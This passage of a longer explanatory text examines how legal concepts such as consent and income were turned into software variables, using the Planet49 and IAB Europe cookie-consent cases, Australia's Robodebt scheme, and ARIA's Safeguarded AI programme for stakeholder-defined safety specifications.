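People consent at a particular moment, for reasons that others can't see, and they may later change their minds. Software that depends on consent usually stores only a yes or a no. The care home tried to record consent with a button. Websites in the European Union use banners and tick boxes, because EU law often requires companies to get people's consent before tracking them online. Regulators and courts have ruled several times on whether the stored value matches what the law means by consent.

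### What the legal definition requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication" of a person's wishes, as quoted in Erasmus University Rotterdam's *How Informed Consent is described in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)*. The person must signify agreement by a statement or a clear affirmative action, and must be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it.

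| Condition | What has to be true | Kind of fact |
|---|---|---|
| freely given | she had a real choice | her circumstances and state of mind |
| informed | she knew what she was agreeing to | her state of mind |
| specific | she agreed to this use of her data | a link between an act and a purpose |
| unambiguous | she did something that signified agreement | an event |
| not withdrawn | she has not taken her agreement back | a history of events |

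A bit, a variable that is either 0 or 1, can record that an event happened. It can also record the simple history in the last row. In temporal logic, the formula (¬withdraw) S give, where S means "since", is true if she gave consent at some moment and has not withdrawn it since. To track this, software only needs to set a bit to 1 when she agrees and to 0 when she withdraws.

This works only if she has a separate bit for each use of her data, since agreeing to one use is not agreeing to another. Everyone who relies on a bit must also see it change. If a company works from a copy, the copy may still be 1 after she has withdrawn consent.

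A server cannot directly record what the first two rows of the table describe. A company can record that an explanation was on her screen, which is a proxy for her having understood it. Article 7 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) requires a company that relies on consent to be able to demonstrate it. This grounding of consent is conservative because it counts a person who privately agreed but left no evidence as not having consented.

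### Planet49 and the box ticked in advance

Planet49, a German company, ran online promotional lotteries with two boxes on the entry form. Visitors had to tick the first, which allowed advertising by post, phone and email, to enter. The second allowed cookies, small files stored on a visitor's device, to track their browsing for advertising. Planet49 had already ticked this box, and visitors who objected had to untick it.

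The German Federation of Consumer Organisations challenged the practice, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, to interpret the law. On 1 October 2019 that court ruled that a box ticked in advance is not valid consent. According to its press release, *Storing cookies requires internet users' active consent* (2019), this applies whether or not the cookies contain personal data.

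The ruling depends on what the stored value can prove. According to *Cookie consent clarity active consent is required* (2019), a summary by the law firm HSF Kramer, the judges held that an "indication" of someone's wishes requires active behaviour. If a visitor leaves a pre-ticked box alone, she may have agreed or may never have read the text beside it, and nobody can objectively tell which.

Suppose 1,000 people enter the lottery. The numbers in this table are invented, on the assumption that nobody ticks an empty box without reading the text.

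| Visitors | Number | Stored value if the box starts ticked | Stored value if the box starts empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| read the text and agree | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| don't read the text | 600 | 1 | 0 |
| read the text and object | 300 | 0 | 0 |

The database contains 700 ones when the box starts ticked, but only 100 of them represent agreement. When the box starts empty, there are 100 ones, and all of them represent agreement. A different event produces a 1 in each case, but the column could have the same name and format, so an engineer who received only the finished table could not tell which event produced the ones.

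Because its grounding of "consent" is conservative, the ruling also discards the agreement of the 100 visitors who read the text and were happy to leave the tick in place. This loss is small because the company can ask them again with an empty box.

An action alone is not enough either. Visitors had to press a button to enter the lottery, but the Court held that pressing it was not specific consent to cookies. It also held that the website must tell visitors how long the cookies last and whether third parties can access them. A company that replaced its ticked box with an empty one could therefore still fail to get valid consent by explaining too little, and the stored bit would not record that.

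The Court applied the definition in an older EU directive, but noted that the GDPR now expressly requires active consent. The GDPR's preamble rules out silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes, as the lawyer Thomas Helbing notes in his commentary *Consent (Article 4(11) GDPR)*.

### From a click to a string

Planet49 used its own form to collect consent for its own partners. Most commercial websites sell advertising space through real-time bidding, an automatic auction that runs while a page loads. The website's auction partners send a description of the visitor to hundreds of companies, which bid to show her an advertisement. The description may include the address of the page and her location, year of birth and interests. All these companies need to know what she has agreed to, but most never deal with her directly.

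In April 2018, IAB Europe, a Brussels trade association that indirectly represents about 5,000 companies, created a shared format for this purpose called the Transparency and Consent Framework (TCF). The Belgian Data Protection Authority's *Decision on the merits 21/2022 of 2 February 2022* (2022) describes how the TCF turns a choice into code.

1. A user opens a website, such as a newspaper's.
2. The website starts a consent management platform, the software that runs the banner.
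3. The platform checks whether the user already has an up-to-date consent string.
4. If she doesn't, it shows her a banner that asks her to agree to the collection and sharing of her data.
5. She makes a choice.
6. The platform encodes the choice as a string of letters, numbers and other characters, which IAB Europe calls the TC String, and places a cookie named euconsent-v2 on her device.

Advertising companies, which the framework calls vendors, then get the string from the platform or from another participant and decode it to find out whether they may use her data and for what purposes.

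The string holds yes-or-no answers for a list of standard purposes and a list of vendors. IAB Europe defined 12 standard purposes, such as "Measure content performance", and the framework had 744 registered vendors in June 2021. The string also records whether the user has objected to uses for which a vendor claims a "legitimate interest", a legal ground that doesn't require consent. Its technical data includes the dates when the platform created and last updated it.

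The consent string limits what a user can express because it stores purposes and vendors as separate lists. This takes 12 + 744 = 756 answers, whereas storing an answer for each purpose with each vendor would take 8,928. Suppose two vendors have both registered for measurement and personalised advertising, and a user wants one to do only the measuring and the other only the advertising. The string cannot record that choice, and if she accepts both purposes and both vendors, each vendor may do both.

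Several parties shaped this grounding before any user saw a banner. IAB Europe chose the purposes, wrote their descriptions and set the rules for the string. Each website decided which vendors could collect data through the site and for which purposes, and the consent platforms designed the screens. Users could only choose among the answers these parties had prepared.

### What the Belgian regulator found

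From 2019, people and campaign groups in several countries complained about the framework. The Belgian Data Protection Authority led the case because IAB Europe has its only registered office in Belgium. Its decision of 2 February 2022 dealt separately with whether anyone had a legal ground for creating and sharing the string, and whether the consent recorded in the string was valid for advertising.

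IAB Europe argued that it needed no legal ground to process the consent string because the string was not personal data. The regulator disagreed, since a consent platform can link the string to the user's IP address, the number that identifies a connection to the internet. The framework's rules did not oblige platforms to ask users before recording their choices, so consent could not be the legal ground. Users also had no contract with IAB Europe that could serve as one.

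That left legitimate interest, which has a three-part test. The regulator accepted that recording people's choices is a legitimate purpose and that the string contained only the data needed for it. The framework failed the third part, which weighs the purpose against the user's interests. Nobody told users about the cookie or their right to object, and many organisations received the string. Users also could not prevent its creation, because even rejecting everything on the banner produced a string that recorded the refusal.

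The regulator found that the consent the platforms collected was not sufficiently free, specific, informed and unambiguous. Some descriptions of purposes were vague or misleading, and the banners did not list the categories of data that vendors would collect. Vendors could also combine the data with information they already held, which users had no way of knowing. There were too many recipients for most users to read about. At one minute for each of the 744 vendors, the reading would take more than 12 hours.

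Withdrawal failed because copies of a bit can go out of date. Suppose a user clicks "accept" on Monday, 100 vendors read her string, and she withdraws her consent on Tuesday. The platform would update the string, but the framework did not send the change to the vendors, so each would learn of it only when it next read her string. The rules required vendors to follow a user's choices in real time, but no mechanism stopped them from relying on an earlier string. After a withdrawal, a vendor might also be unable to tell whose data it should stop using, because it could no longer access that user's data.

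The regulator also found that a consent platform could forge a string, producing a "false consent" from a user for every purpose and vendor. IAB Europe (2022) replied in a Q&A that tampering clearly violates its policies and that it can enforce them by contract.

As with the Uber car, a formal check could succeed here on a false premise. The rule G (use ⇒ yes) lets a vendor use someone's data only when its copy of her consent string contains a yes. The vendor's log would satisfy this rule even if the user had not understood the banner, she had withdrawn consent a day earlier, or a platform had invented her answer.

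The regulator fined IAB Europe €250,000 and gave it two months to submit a plan for correcting the framework. Among other things, it ordered IAB Europe to find a valid legal ground for the string, protect the string's integrity, and prevent platforms from ticking consent by default, a practice the EU court had rejected in Planet49.

### What the two courts decided

IAB Europe appealed to the Market Court, a section of the Brussels Court of Appeal. In September 2022 that court referred questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union about the status of the string and the role of IAB Europe. It did not ask whether a click on the banner was valid consent.

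According to the official summary of *Case C-604/22, IAB Europe* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 7 March 2024 that a consent string is personal data if someone can link it by reasonable means to an identifier such as an IP address, and so identify the user. This holds even though IAB Europe cannot make the link without outside help.

The second answer concerned responsibility. Under the GDPR, a "controller" is whoever determines why and how personal data are processed. Brussels Court of Appeal (2025) quotes the ruling that a trade association is a joint controller if it influences the processing for its own purposes and so determines, with its members, why and how it happens. The association is not automatically responsible for what others later do with users' preferences, such as targeting advertisements.

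IAB Europe described itself as offering a standard, and it had no direct access to the consent strings. The ruling means that writing detailed, binding rules for how others record consent can still be enough to make an organisation legally responsible for the records.

The Market Court applied these answers on 14 May 2025. It held that the string was personal data and that IAB Europe was jointly responsible with the framework's participants for storing users' choices in it. It agreed with the regulator that there was no legal ground for the string. IAB Europe could not rely on consent, because it had never asked users to consent to a string that identifies them. The judges called this "even more egregious" where users had indicated they did not want to share data with anyone.

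The court also upheld the finding on security. IAB Europe checked the platforms' software once, in advance, which prevents unreadable or incorrect strings. It did not check individual strings, and the court held that only such checks could prevent vendors from falsifying consent.

However, the Market Court rejected the view that IAB Europe was a controller for processing that takes place entirely within OpenRTB, the auction protocol. It found that the regulator had contradicted itself by treating IAB Europe as jointly responsible for the related processing in one passage and stating in another that it was not a controller in that context.

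| Question | Regulator, 2022 | Court of Justice, 2024 | Market Court, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the string personal data? | yes | yes, if someone can reasonably link it to an identifier | yes |
| Is IAB Europe jointly responsible for the string? | yes | yes, if it helps determine why and how others process it | yes |
| Is IAB Europe responsible for processing in the auction? | contradictory passages | not automatically | no |
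| Is there a legal ground for the string? | no | not asked | no |
| Is consent through the banner valid for advertising? | no | not asked | reasons on legal grounds deal with the string |

Reports of the case most easily mislead on the point in the last row. The Belgian Data Protection Authority found that the banners did not produce valid consent, and its page on the judgment, *The Market Court rules in the IAB Europe case* (2025), states that the court confirmed the infringements and the fine. But the court's discussion of legal grounds concerns IAB Europe's own processing of the string, with no comparable analysis of whether a user who clicks "accept" has agreed to the auction. Neither court held that every consent banner is illegal.

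The parties also disagreed about who had won. IAB Europe (2025) welcomed the judgment as confirmation of its limited role and stressed that the court had annulled the decision. The complainants' lawyers, Debusseré and Roex, replied in *Facts about the Brussels Court of Appeal judgement of 14 May 2025* that the annulment covered only three points, two of them procedural defects that the court had corrected itself. The regulator took a position between the two, acknowledging that the court annulled the decision on procedural grounds. In practice, the €250,000 fine and the legal findings about the string remain.

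### Strings already collected

The regulator decided that it could not order IAB Europe to delete every existing string, because the association has no technical control over strings once the platforms have created them and stored them on users' devices. Millions of people could therefore still have old strings on their devices, even if they had new rights in principle. The regulator held the platforms and websites responsible for deleting, and no longer using, any data they had collected unlawfully.

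IAB Europe had to delete any consent strings it still held from the "global scope" option, under which a choice on one website applied on every website that used the option. It told its members that they need not delete all data collected through the framework, pointing out that the decision had not established a breach by any particular vendor, website or platform.

Software can change the format of the old strings, but it cannot convert them to the stricter definition, because a stored yes does not show whether the user understood the banner. The only sound way to bring such a record up to the new standard is to ask the user again. This problem is common when a definition changes, because a record keeps only the distinctions that someone chose to store at the time.

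The framework also changed while the case was in progress. The Belgian Data Protection Authority approved IAB Europe's correction plan on 11 January 2023 and allowed six months to carry it out. The regulator suspended this period on 16 March 2023 because of another appeal, according to the regulator's *The BE DPA to restore order to the online advertising industry* (2022, later updated). IAB Europe released version 2.2 of the framework in May 2023. The Market Court's judgment two years later covered only version 2.0, so it does not settle whether the current banners and strings meet the legal definition.

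### Consent with more structure than a bit

A better record would store events. For each company and purpose, it could include the text on the screen, the user's action and its time, any later withdrawal, and when each recipient learned of the withdrawal. Software could then calculate whether consent was in force on any date. If a court later required, for example, that the text name every recipient, an auditor could search the stored texts to find which records meet the requirement.

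The Data Privacy Vocabulary, from a community group of the World Wide Web Consortium, has terms for building such records. It distinguishes consent that a company has requested from consent that a person has given, refused or withdrawn, or that has expired. A single bit would be 0 both for someone who refused and for someone who never saw the question, and the difference matters when a website is deciding whether it may ask for consent.

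The Belgian case arose partly because a record of people's privacy choices was itself personal data that circulated among hundreds of companies. A full history would reveal more about a user than the string does, so the company would need a legal ground for keeping it and would have to limit who could read it. It still would not show whether the user understood the text or felt free to refuse.

Another approach lets people state their choices once, in a form that every website can read. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR that would require websites to respect such machine-readable signals, which a browser could send. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must approve any change to the GDPR.

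A browser signal would move part of the grounding from the website's banner to the browser's settings, where browser makers would choose the default and the wording. A browser that came with "accept" switched on would reproduce the ticked box from Planet49 on every website. Consent must also be specific. IAB Europe ended its global scope option in 2021 partly because several regulators wanted users to know clearly which websites their choices applied to. A general "yes" would raise the same objection, but the law sets no conditions for declining, so a single bit is much better suited to recording a refusal.

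## "Income": Australia's Robodebt scheme

Robodebt is the popular name for an automated programme that the Australian government used between July 2015 and November 2019 to recover welfare benefits it believed it had overpaid. These benefits depend on a person's income, and the law required officials to measure that income fortnight by fortnight. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, instead took annual figures from the tax office and divided them evenly across the year's fortnights. IAB Europe had some freedom in turning a vague legal term into code, but the department had much less because the law had already specified the variable.

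### Fortnightly pay and annual totals

According to the Federal Court judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021), the income tests in the Social Security Act 1991 have applied to each fortnight since July 2010. A casual worker's benefit can therefore change every fortnight. Recipients had to report their income each fortnight, while the tax office held employers' reports of what they had paid each recipient over longer periods, often a whole year.

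*Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's investigation of six people involved in the scheme, describes the calculation. Software divided a person's annual income evenly among the fortnights of the year and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the department asked for evidence that the person had reported correctly, and demanded repayment if they couldn't provide it.

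Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits for the next 13, truthfully reporting zero income each time. Her annual income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The system counts that A$1,000 as unreported income in every fortnight she was on benefits, or A$13,000 in all.

The size of her debt depends on the income test. In a simplified, invented example, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100. An income of A$1,000 would reduce it by A$450, so over 13 fortnights she would owe 13 × A$450 = A$5,850. The scheme could also add a 10 per cent penalty. The average understates her income while she was working, but she claimed no benefit then, so no underpayment offsets the debt.

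The next table compares her with two other people who earned A$26,000, claimed benefits in the last 13 fortnights and reported no income.

| Earnings | Income per benefit fortnight | Average used | True overpayment | Debt from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A$2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$1,000 | A$0 | A$5,850 |
| A$1,000 in all 26 fortnights | A$1,000 | A$1,000 | A$5,850 | A$5,850 |
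| A$2,000 in each of the last 13 fortnights | A$2,000 | A$1,000 | A$6,500 | A$5,850 |

The method gives the right answer only for the person with steady earnings. It charges the honest woman and undercharges the person who hid the most. All three have the same annual total, so even better software would need another variable, such as payslips or the dates of the job, to tell them apart. Uneven earnings are common among the people the scheme targeted. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* cites official statistics from 2014, when pay varied between pay periods for about 53 per cent of casual workers.

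The department often averaged income over the employment period that the employer had entered. If that period matched the woman's 13 fortnights of work, she would have had no debt. But employers did not have to give a period more precise than the financial year, so whether she owed A$5,850 could depend on whether a former employer had entered exact dates.

### Who chose the average

A royal commission, a public inquiry with powers to demand evidence, investigated the scheme and reported in July 2023. The overview of its report, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), attributes the design to employees of the Department of Human Services. According to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*, they set out the main features in an internal memo of June 2014 that identified no legal barrier.

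A second department, Social Services, was responsible for welfare policy. Late in 2014 its lawyers warned that averaging might not be consistent with the Act, because the Act required officials to consider what a person had actually earned or received in each fortnight. Its policy staff added that debts calculated this way might be wrong. In February 2015, Human Services told ministers about Social Services' advice that the scheme would need a change in the law. On 20 February, Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, agreed that the two departments should develop the proposal and work on the necessary changes.

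By 3 March the draft proposal for Cabinet stated that no legislation was required. It did not mention averaging, and it stated that the new approach would not change how officials assessed income or calculated overpayments, a claim the Royal Commission found false. A Cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March, so ministers authorised the scheme based on a document that left out the change of variable.

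The inquiry found that Morrison knew the proposal involved averaging and that he "allowed Cabinet to be misled" by not asking why the legal advice appeared to have reversed. The Federal Court judge Beach (2026) quotes this passage in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. The National Anti-Corruption Commission instead considered whether anyone had engaged in corrupt conduct as its own Act defines it. It cleared Morrison and three officials, but found that a general manager at Human Services had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services officers while they prepared the proposal.

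### Five years of legal advice

The departments received several more opinions while the scheme was running, and only one supported it.

| Date | Adviser | Advice on averaging | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| late 2014 | lawyers at Social Services | might not be consistent with the Act | the Cabinet proposal left it out |
| early 2017 | a lawyer at Social Services | allowed "as a last resort" if the person gave no information | Social Services sent it to the Ombudsman |
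| August 2018 | the law firm Clayton Utz, in draft | not allowed | nobody finalised the draft or acted on it |
| March 2019 | the government's own law office | could not establish a debt for a litigant with uneven earnings | Human Services sought a higher opinion |
| September 2019 | the Solicitor-General | could not support a debt without further evidence of steady income | the government settled a court case and ended the practice |

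The 2017 opinion cited no legislation or case law. The inquiry found that it was incorrect and that pressure on the lawyer had influenced it. It still mattered because the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, was examining the scheme at the time. His April 2017 report concluded that the system calculated accurate debts from the available information and that its rules reflected the law. Ministers cited the report for years as proof that the scheme was lawful.

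The Ombudsman had seen both the 2014 and the 2017 opinions, along with a false explanation that the process had changed in between. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior official at Social Services had intentionally misled him. Even without that deception, the conclusion about accuracy would have been a weak assurance. The software could divide A$26,000 by 26 correctly, and every debt would be accurate relative to the data but wrong for anyone like the woman in the example.

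### What recipients had to disprove

For years before Robodebt, Human Services compared its records with tax data and used the differences to select files for checking. Staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. An officer looked through each file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required the employer to provide detailed pay records. Officials sometimes used averages, often after the recipient had agreed that the average matched her real income.

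Robodebt treated the annual figure as evidence of a debt, which the recipient then had to disprove. The Royal Commission described several reasons why many could not. The reviews went back about five years, but the department's website had advised people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or would not help. The first letters omitted the compliance team's phone number so that people would have to respond online, and many letters went to old addresses or to online accounts that people no longer checked.

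Answering the letter could harm recipients as much as ignoring it. The letter gave an employer's name and an annual amount and asked the recipient to confirm or correct them. If the woman in the example truthfully confirmed that she had earned A$26,000 that year, the system could use her answer to create a debt. Nobody had warned recipients that confirming the annual amount would count as confirming that they had earned it evenly across every fortnight.

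In pilots in 2015, only about 40 per cent of people made contact, so the department could have expected to apply averaging to most recipients. By 27 January 2017 it had used averages to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, so recipients who wanted to challenge a debt first had to work out that the department had averaged their pay.

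### The government's reasons

The government had a legitimate aim, since some recipients understate their earnings and the public has an interest in recovering the money. The department had identified 866,857 possible overpayments over three financial years. At 20,000 manual reviews a year, checking them all would have taken 43 years. Annual tax data covered nearly everyone with an employer and came from a third party with no stake in the recipient's benefit. The government expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

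Officials also argued that averaging was fair because recipients knew when they had worked and the department had given them a chance to correct the figures. When the Ombudsman raised doubts again in 2018, the department replied that averaging was the best available evidence and that it used averages only for people who had not taken that chance. On this view, requiring a complete set of payslips before the department could act would reward people who ignored its letters.

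Matching tax data against benefit records did find some real overpayments. Murphy counted about 202,000 people in the later class action who were to receive no payment from its first settlement. The department had calculated most of their final debts from payslips, bank statements and other information they had provided, rather than from averages.

An average is the best available evidence only if nobody tries to get better evidence. The department still had legal powers to get pay records from employers, and its officers had used them routinely. It also had a report from the recipient for each fortnight on benefits, which might be false but at least covered the right period. Averaging was not a last resort either, since it produced three-quarters of the debts.

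The problem was also smaller than it seemed. A difference between annual tax data and reported income did not necessarily indicate an overpayment, and earlier manual reviews had probably recovered most of the money at stake, because staff had picked the largest discrepancies. The Royal Commission concluded that the department had overestimated the number and average size of the debts, and that the scheme would never have achieved its promised savings.

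### Tribunals and courts

Recipients could ask the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, to cancel a debt. According to Murphy, the tribunal had rejected averaging as the basis for a debt in about 29 decisions by 30 May 2017. The department followed each decision for the person concerned but kept using the method for everyone else. It did not appeal, though an appeal could have produced a ruling for all cases. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this first level, so other recipients and their lawyers could not easily learn of them.

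Two recipients, Masterton and Amato, brought cases in the Federal Court in 2019. In Masterton's case, the department used other evidence to recalculate the debt as zero, hoping to end the case before the judge ruled on averaging. After the Solicitor-General's opinion, the government settled with Amato. On 27 November 2019, it consented to a declaration that the information behind the demand could not have satisfied a decision-maker that Amato owed the debt.

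A class action had begun eight days earlier. In 2020 the government promised to refund money it had collected on averaged debts and to cancel the rest. It still argued in court that it could keep money from people who had in fact been overpaid, even if its original calculation was invalid. The parties agreed to settle on the first day of the trial, in November 2020, and Murphy approved the A$112 million settlement in June 2021. The refunds were separate, so the settlement mostly compensated people for interest.

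Murphy found that the Commonwealth had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, or almost A$2,000 each. The Royal Commission's totals are slightly lower, at A$1.751 billion and A$746 million.

Under the 2021 declaration, a debt decision was invalid if the benefit depended on fortnightly income and the department assumed that the person earned more in a fortnight than she reported, relying only on averaged tax data, with no evidence that her income was steady or other support for the assumption. The department can therefore still use an average where other evidence, such as a contract for a fixed wage, shows that pay didn't vary. In Jackson's account of requirements, steady pay is an assumption about the world that connects the rule to the machine's data, and under the declaration the department needs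 evidence for it in each case.

In 2021, Murphy saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The inquiry then made thousands of documents public, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Two members of the class action sought to appeal against the settlement, arguing that officials had committed misfeasance in public office. One element of misfeasance is that the official knew the act was unlawful or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The parties agreed on new terms after mediation in July 2025.

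Beach set aside the 2021 approval and approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026. The government will pay up to A$548.5 million on top of the earlier A$112 million. Up to A$475 million of the new money is for compensation, and the rest covers legal and administrative costs. The company that funded the appeal will receive A$35 million from the compensation. About 116,000 people have registered.

People from whom the government collected money on averaged debts can take a fixed A$1,750, unless their recalculated debt was at least as large as the amount collected. Others with averaged debts can take A$1,000 if they show that the debt caused them loss. Anyone in these groups can apply for an individual assessment instead. People who suffered psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them can also apply for one if a Robodebt contributed to the death. People whose debts never involved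 averaging receive nothing. The fixed payments should be complete by February 2027 and the individual ones by the end of July 2028.

The parties settled, so no court tried the misfeasance claim. The government also consented to the declarations on averaging, so it was the tribunal that held hearings and gave reasons for rejecting averaging.

### Who may choose the variable

An agency has to work with the data it can obtain, and laws often let it choose its evidence. The department therefore had good grounds to use annual income totals to decide which files to examine, since a wrong guess at that stage wastes some of an officer's time. It had no comparable grounds for using those totals to determine debts. Evidence of fortnightly income can be imperfect, but replacing fortnightly income with an annual average changes the conditions under which a person owes money.

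Parliament could have made that change by passing an Act that based benefits on average annual income, and the woman in the example would then really have been overpaid. On the invented figures, she would also have been entitled to only A$50 a fortnight while she had no job. Fortnightly assessment exists to help people in the weeks when they earn little. According to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, Australia had amended its welfare law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage recipients to take part-time and casual work, which tends to produce uneven pay. Applying a new rule to past years would also have taken away benefits that people were entitled to when they received them. The Royal Commission thought such a bill would certainly have met opposition, which is a reason to put the choice to a vote.

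Courts make the final decision on what an Act means, but only after somebody brings a case. In Robodebt that took four years, partly because the department ended individual disputes without testing the method. Courts are a poor safeguard against a wrong variable if each affected person has to discover the error herself and the agency may treat each defeat as an isolated mistake.

The recipient knew the facts best, although that did not entitle her to decide what "income" meant. Her knowledge was a reason to ask her a clear question, in the unit the law used, while she could still answer it. It did not justify counting her silence against her. The EU's court had similarly refused to treat a pre-ticked box that a user had left unchanged as consent. An agency may reasonably expect people to keep records and correct mistakes if it tells them so in advance, but Human Services had told them that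 keeping records for six months was enough.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that proposals to Cabinet state whether they need a change in the law and include any legal advice on the point. For automated decisions, it recommended a clear route to review, an explanation in plain language, and publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. If the rules and algorithms had been published in 2015, a welfare lawyer could have seen that the software divided a year's pay by the number of fortnights and objected before the first debt notice went out.

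## Asking the affected public: the Safeguarded AI programme

Most of Australia's welfare recipients learned how the government had measured their income only after a debt notice arrived, if they learned it at all. Safeguarded AI, a British research programme, aims to involve the people a system affects before anyone relies on it. The idea goes back to Dalrymple and colleagues, who require a safety specification to encode society's risk criteria, "which should ideally be determined by collective deliberation". Because of the word "ideally", a system can meet their definition of guaranteed safe AI even if its developer chose the criteria alone.

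The same paper puts direct judgement by a pool of people at level 1 on its scale of specifications, one step above having no specification. The public would therefore help shape a formal specification, and somebody else would have to turn the public's conclusions into predicates.

### Experts write, stakeholders deliberate

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research for the British government, has backed the programme with £59 million. The original aim was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that checks whether other AI systems keep within agreed specifications. In *Safeguarded AI* (2024), Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, planned for domain experts without mathematical training to write the models and specifications with the help of AI assistants, and for teams of people to audit the models. Diverse groups of stakeholders would deliberate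 about acceptable risks and safety specifications, and decide whether each deployment, release or publication should go ahead.

Dalrymple included the stakeholders because of a danger in the programme itself. If researchers find a way to make AI systems obey any specification, it will work equally well for specifications that ignore some of the people they affect.

Dalrymple's example of a specification limits the probability that an AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. The formula contains the predicate "Injured", which can be defined in the same language as the model of the world. Stakeholders can easily debate the limit, which is a number in the formula, but the definition of "Injured" is inside the model, where the experts work. He acknowledges in a footnote that even a transparent model has free parameters, and that these and the model's structure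 can encode bias "in hard-to-notice ways". The care home's 20-kilogram threshold for a person is one such parameter.

### What changed in 2026

In May 2026 a new director, Nora Ammann, published a second thesis. By then ARIA had moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to building tools for modelling and verification, because frontier AI was advancing faster than it had expected. It had also come to see international agreement on gatekeepers as less likely. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

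Ammann gives a reason in *Safeguarded AI* to pay more attention to definitions as verification improves. AI systems may write proofs far too long for anyone to read, but a small, trusted program can check each step. People then need to trust only the checker, the specification and the assumptions behind it. For the care robot, nobody would have to read the proof that it never lifts a person without consent, but somebody would still have to read the line that defines a person as a warm load above 20 kilograms.

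The programme therefore funds work on interfaces for people. Elicitation tools should help stakeholders express goals and assumptions, including tacit knowledge and knowledge divided among several parties. Auditing tools should reveal edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. In the care home, an auditing tool would be useful if it showed the staff an 18-kilogram load that the robot could lift without anyone's consent.

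The sociotechnical integration strand remains, but its description no longer includes decisions on whether a deployment goes ahead. It covers ways to elicit and combine preferences, make proofs portable and trustworthy, and keep institutions accountable. Portability complicates public consultation because a proof moved from one care home to another brings definitions that the second home's residents had no part in choosing.

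Ammann's test of success is whether specifications come close to "what affected publics would endorse on reflection". This standard protects people from being held to a hasty answer, but someone has to judge what they would think after reflection, and that person may not be one of the affected people. They may also have no settled view to find. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists as an unsolved problem that people's preferences can be malleable, incomplete, or formed while they are being asked.

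### The six funded teams

The call for proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams of economists, lawyers, and social and political scientists for up to 18 months. ARIA wanted results that others could build into the programme, such as mathematical theories, algorithms, and decision procedures that an organisation could adopt in its bylaws. It planned to later spend another £1 million studying the effects of these systems on society.

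The team page of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme lists six projects. The last column of this table compares their stated subjects with the problem of deciding what a word covers.

| Project | Leaders | Could it settle who counts as a "person"? |
|---|---|---|
| Law-following AI | Cullen O'Keefe | only where a law defines the word |
| Field Building for Better Formal Models of Society | Joe Edelman, Ryan Lowe | indirectly, if better models describe people in more detail |
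| AI-enabled Governance Models for Advanced AI R&D Organisations | Alex Petropoulos | indirectly, by changing who decides inside a developer |
| Privacy-preserving AI Safety Verification | Pascal Berrang, Mirco Giacobbe, Yang Zhang | no |
| Aggregating Safety Preferences for AI Systems | Markus Brill | only by combining answers that people already have |
| Deliberative AI Specifications and Infrastructure | Aviv Ovadya | yes, if the panels discuss predicates |

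ARIA's page lists titles and leaders but no results. The agency planned to choose the teams in February 2025, so the 18 months were due to end around the autumn of 2026.

Ovadya's project is the most relevant. His organisation, the AI & Democracy Foundation, describes it in *Adoption* as designing and coordinating "deliberative processes for defining formal safety specifications". A complete specification includes its predicates, so a panel could discuss who counts as a person. But neither this description nor the titles of the other five projects mention the meaning of words, while acceptable risk appears throughout ARIA's documents.

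### Acceptable risk and the meaning of a word

Among other tools, ARIA asked for a way to elicit societal risk curves, which the nuclear and aviation industries use to decide which risks are acceptable. For each number N, such a curve shows how often accidents kill at least N people. A panel could draw the curve it is willing to accept, and a verifier could compare a system's risk with that curve.

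A risk curve depends on an earlier decision about who counts as a person. Suppose a panel accepts one serious injury in every million lifts. If the robot drops the visiting child and its model doesn't classify her as a person, the model records no injury. The robot stays within the panel's limit, and the panel may never learn that the limit didn't cover children.

People can also settle disagreements about a number by methods that don't work for a word. If nine panel members each name the highest risk they would accept, and each prefers limits closer to their own, the median limit would win a vote against any other. Bargaining is another option that ARIA asked the teams to explore. In the best-known solution, named after the mathematician John Nash, the parties choose the outcome that maximises the product of their gains over what each would get without an agreement.

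Suppose the care home's residents want the robot to refuse every doubtful lift, and the managers want it to refuse none. If x is the share refused, the residents score x and the managers 1 − x. If both would score zero without an agreement, the product of their gains, x(1 − x), is largest at x = 0.5, so the robot refuses half of the doubtful lifts. If the managers can do without the robot more easily and would score 0.4 without an agreement, the product becomes x(0.6 − x), and the robot refuses only 30 per cent. The result depends on what each side would get if talks failed, much as a measure of harm depends on the default outcome used for comparison.

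The parties can't settle whether a child is a person by compromise. They could bargain over the weight threshold and agree on 15 kilograms instead of 20, but neither side thinks a person begins at 15 kilograms.

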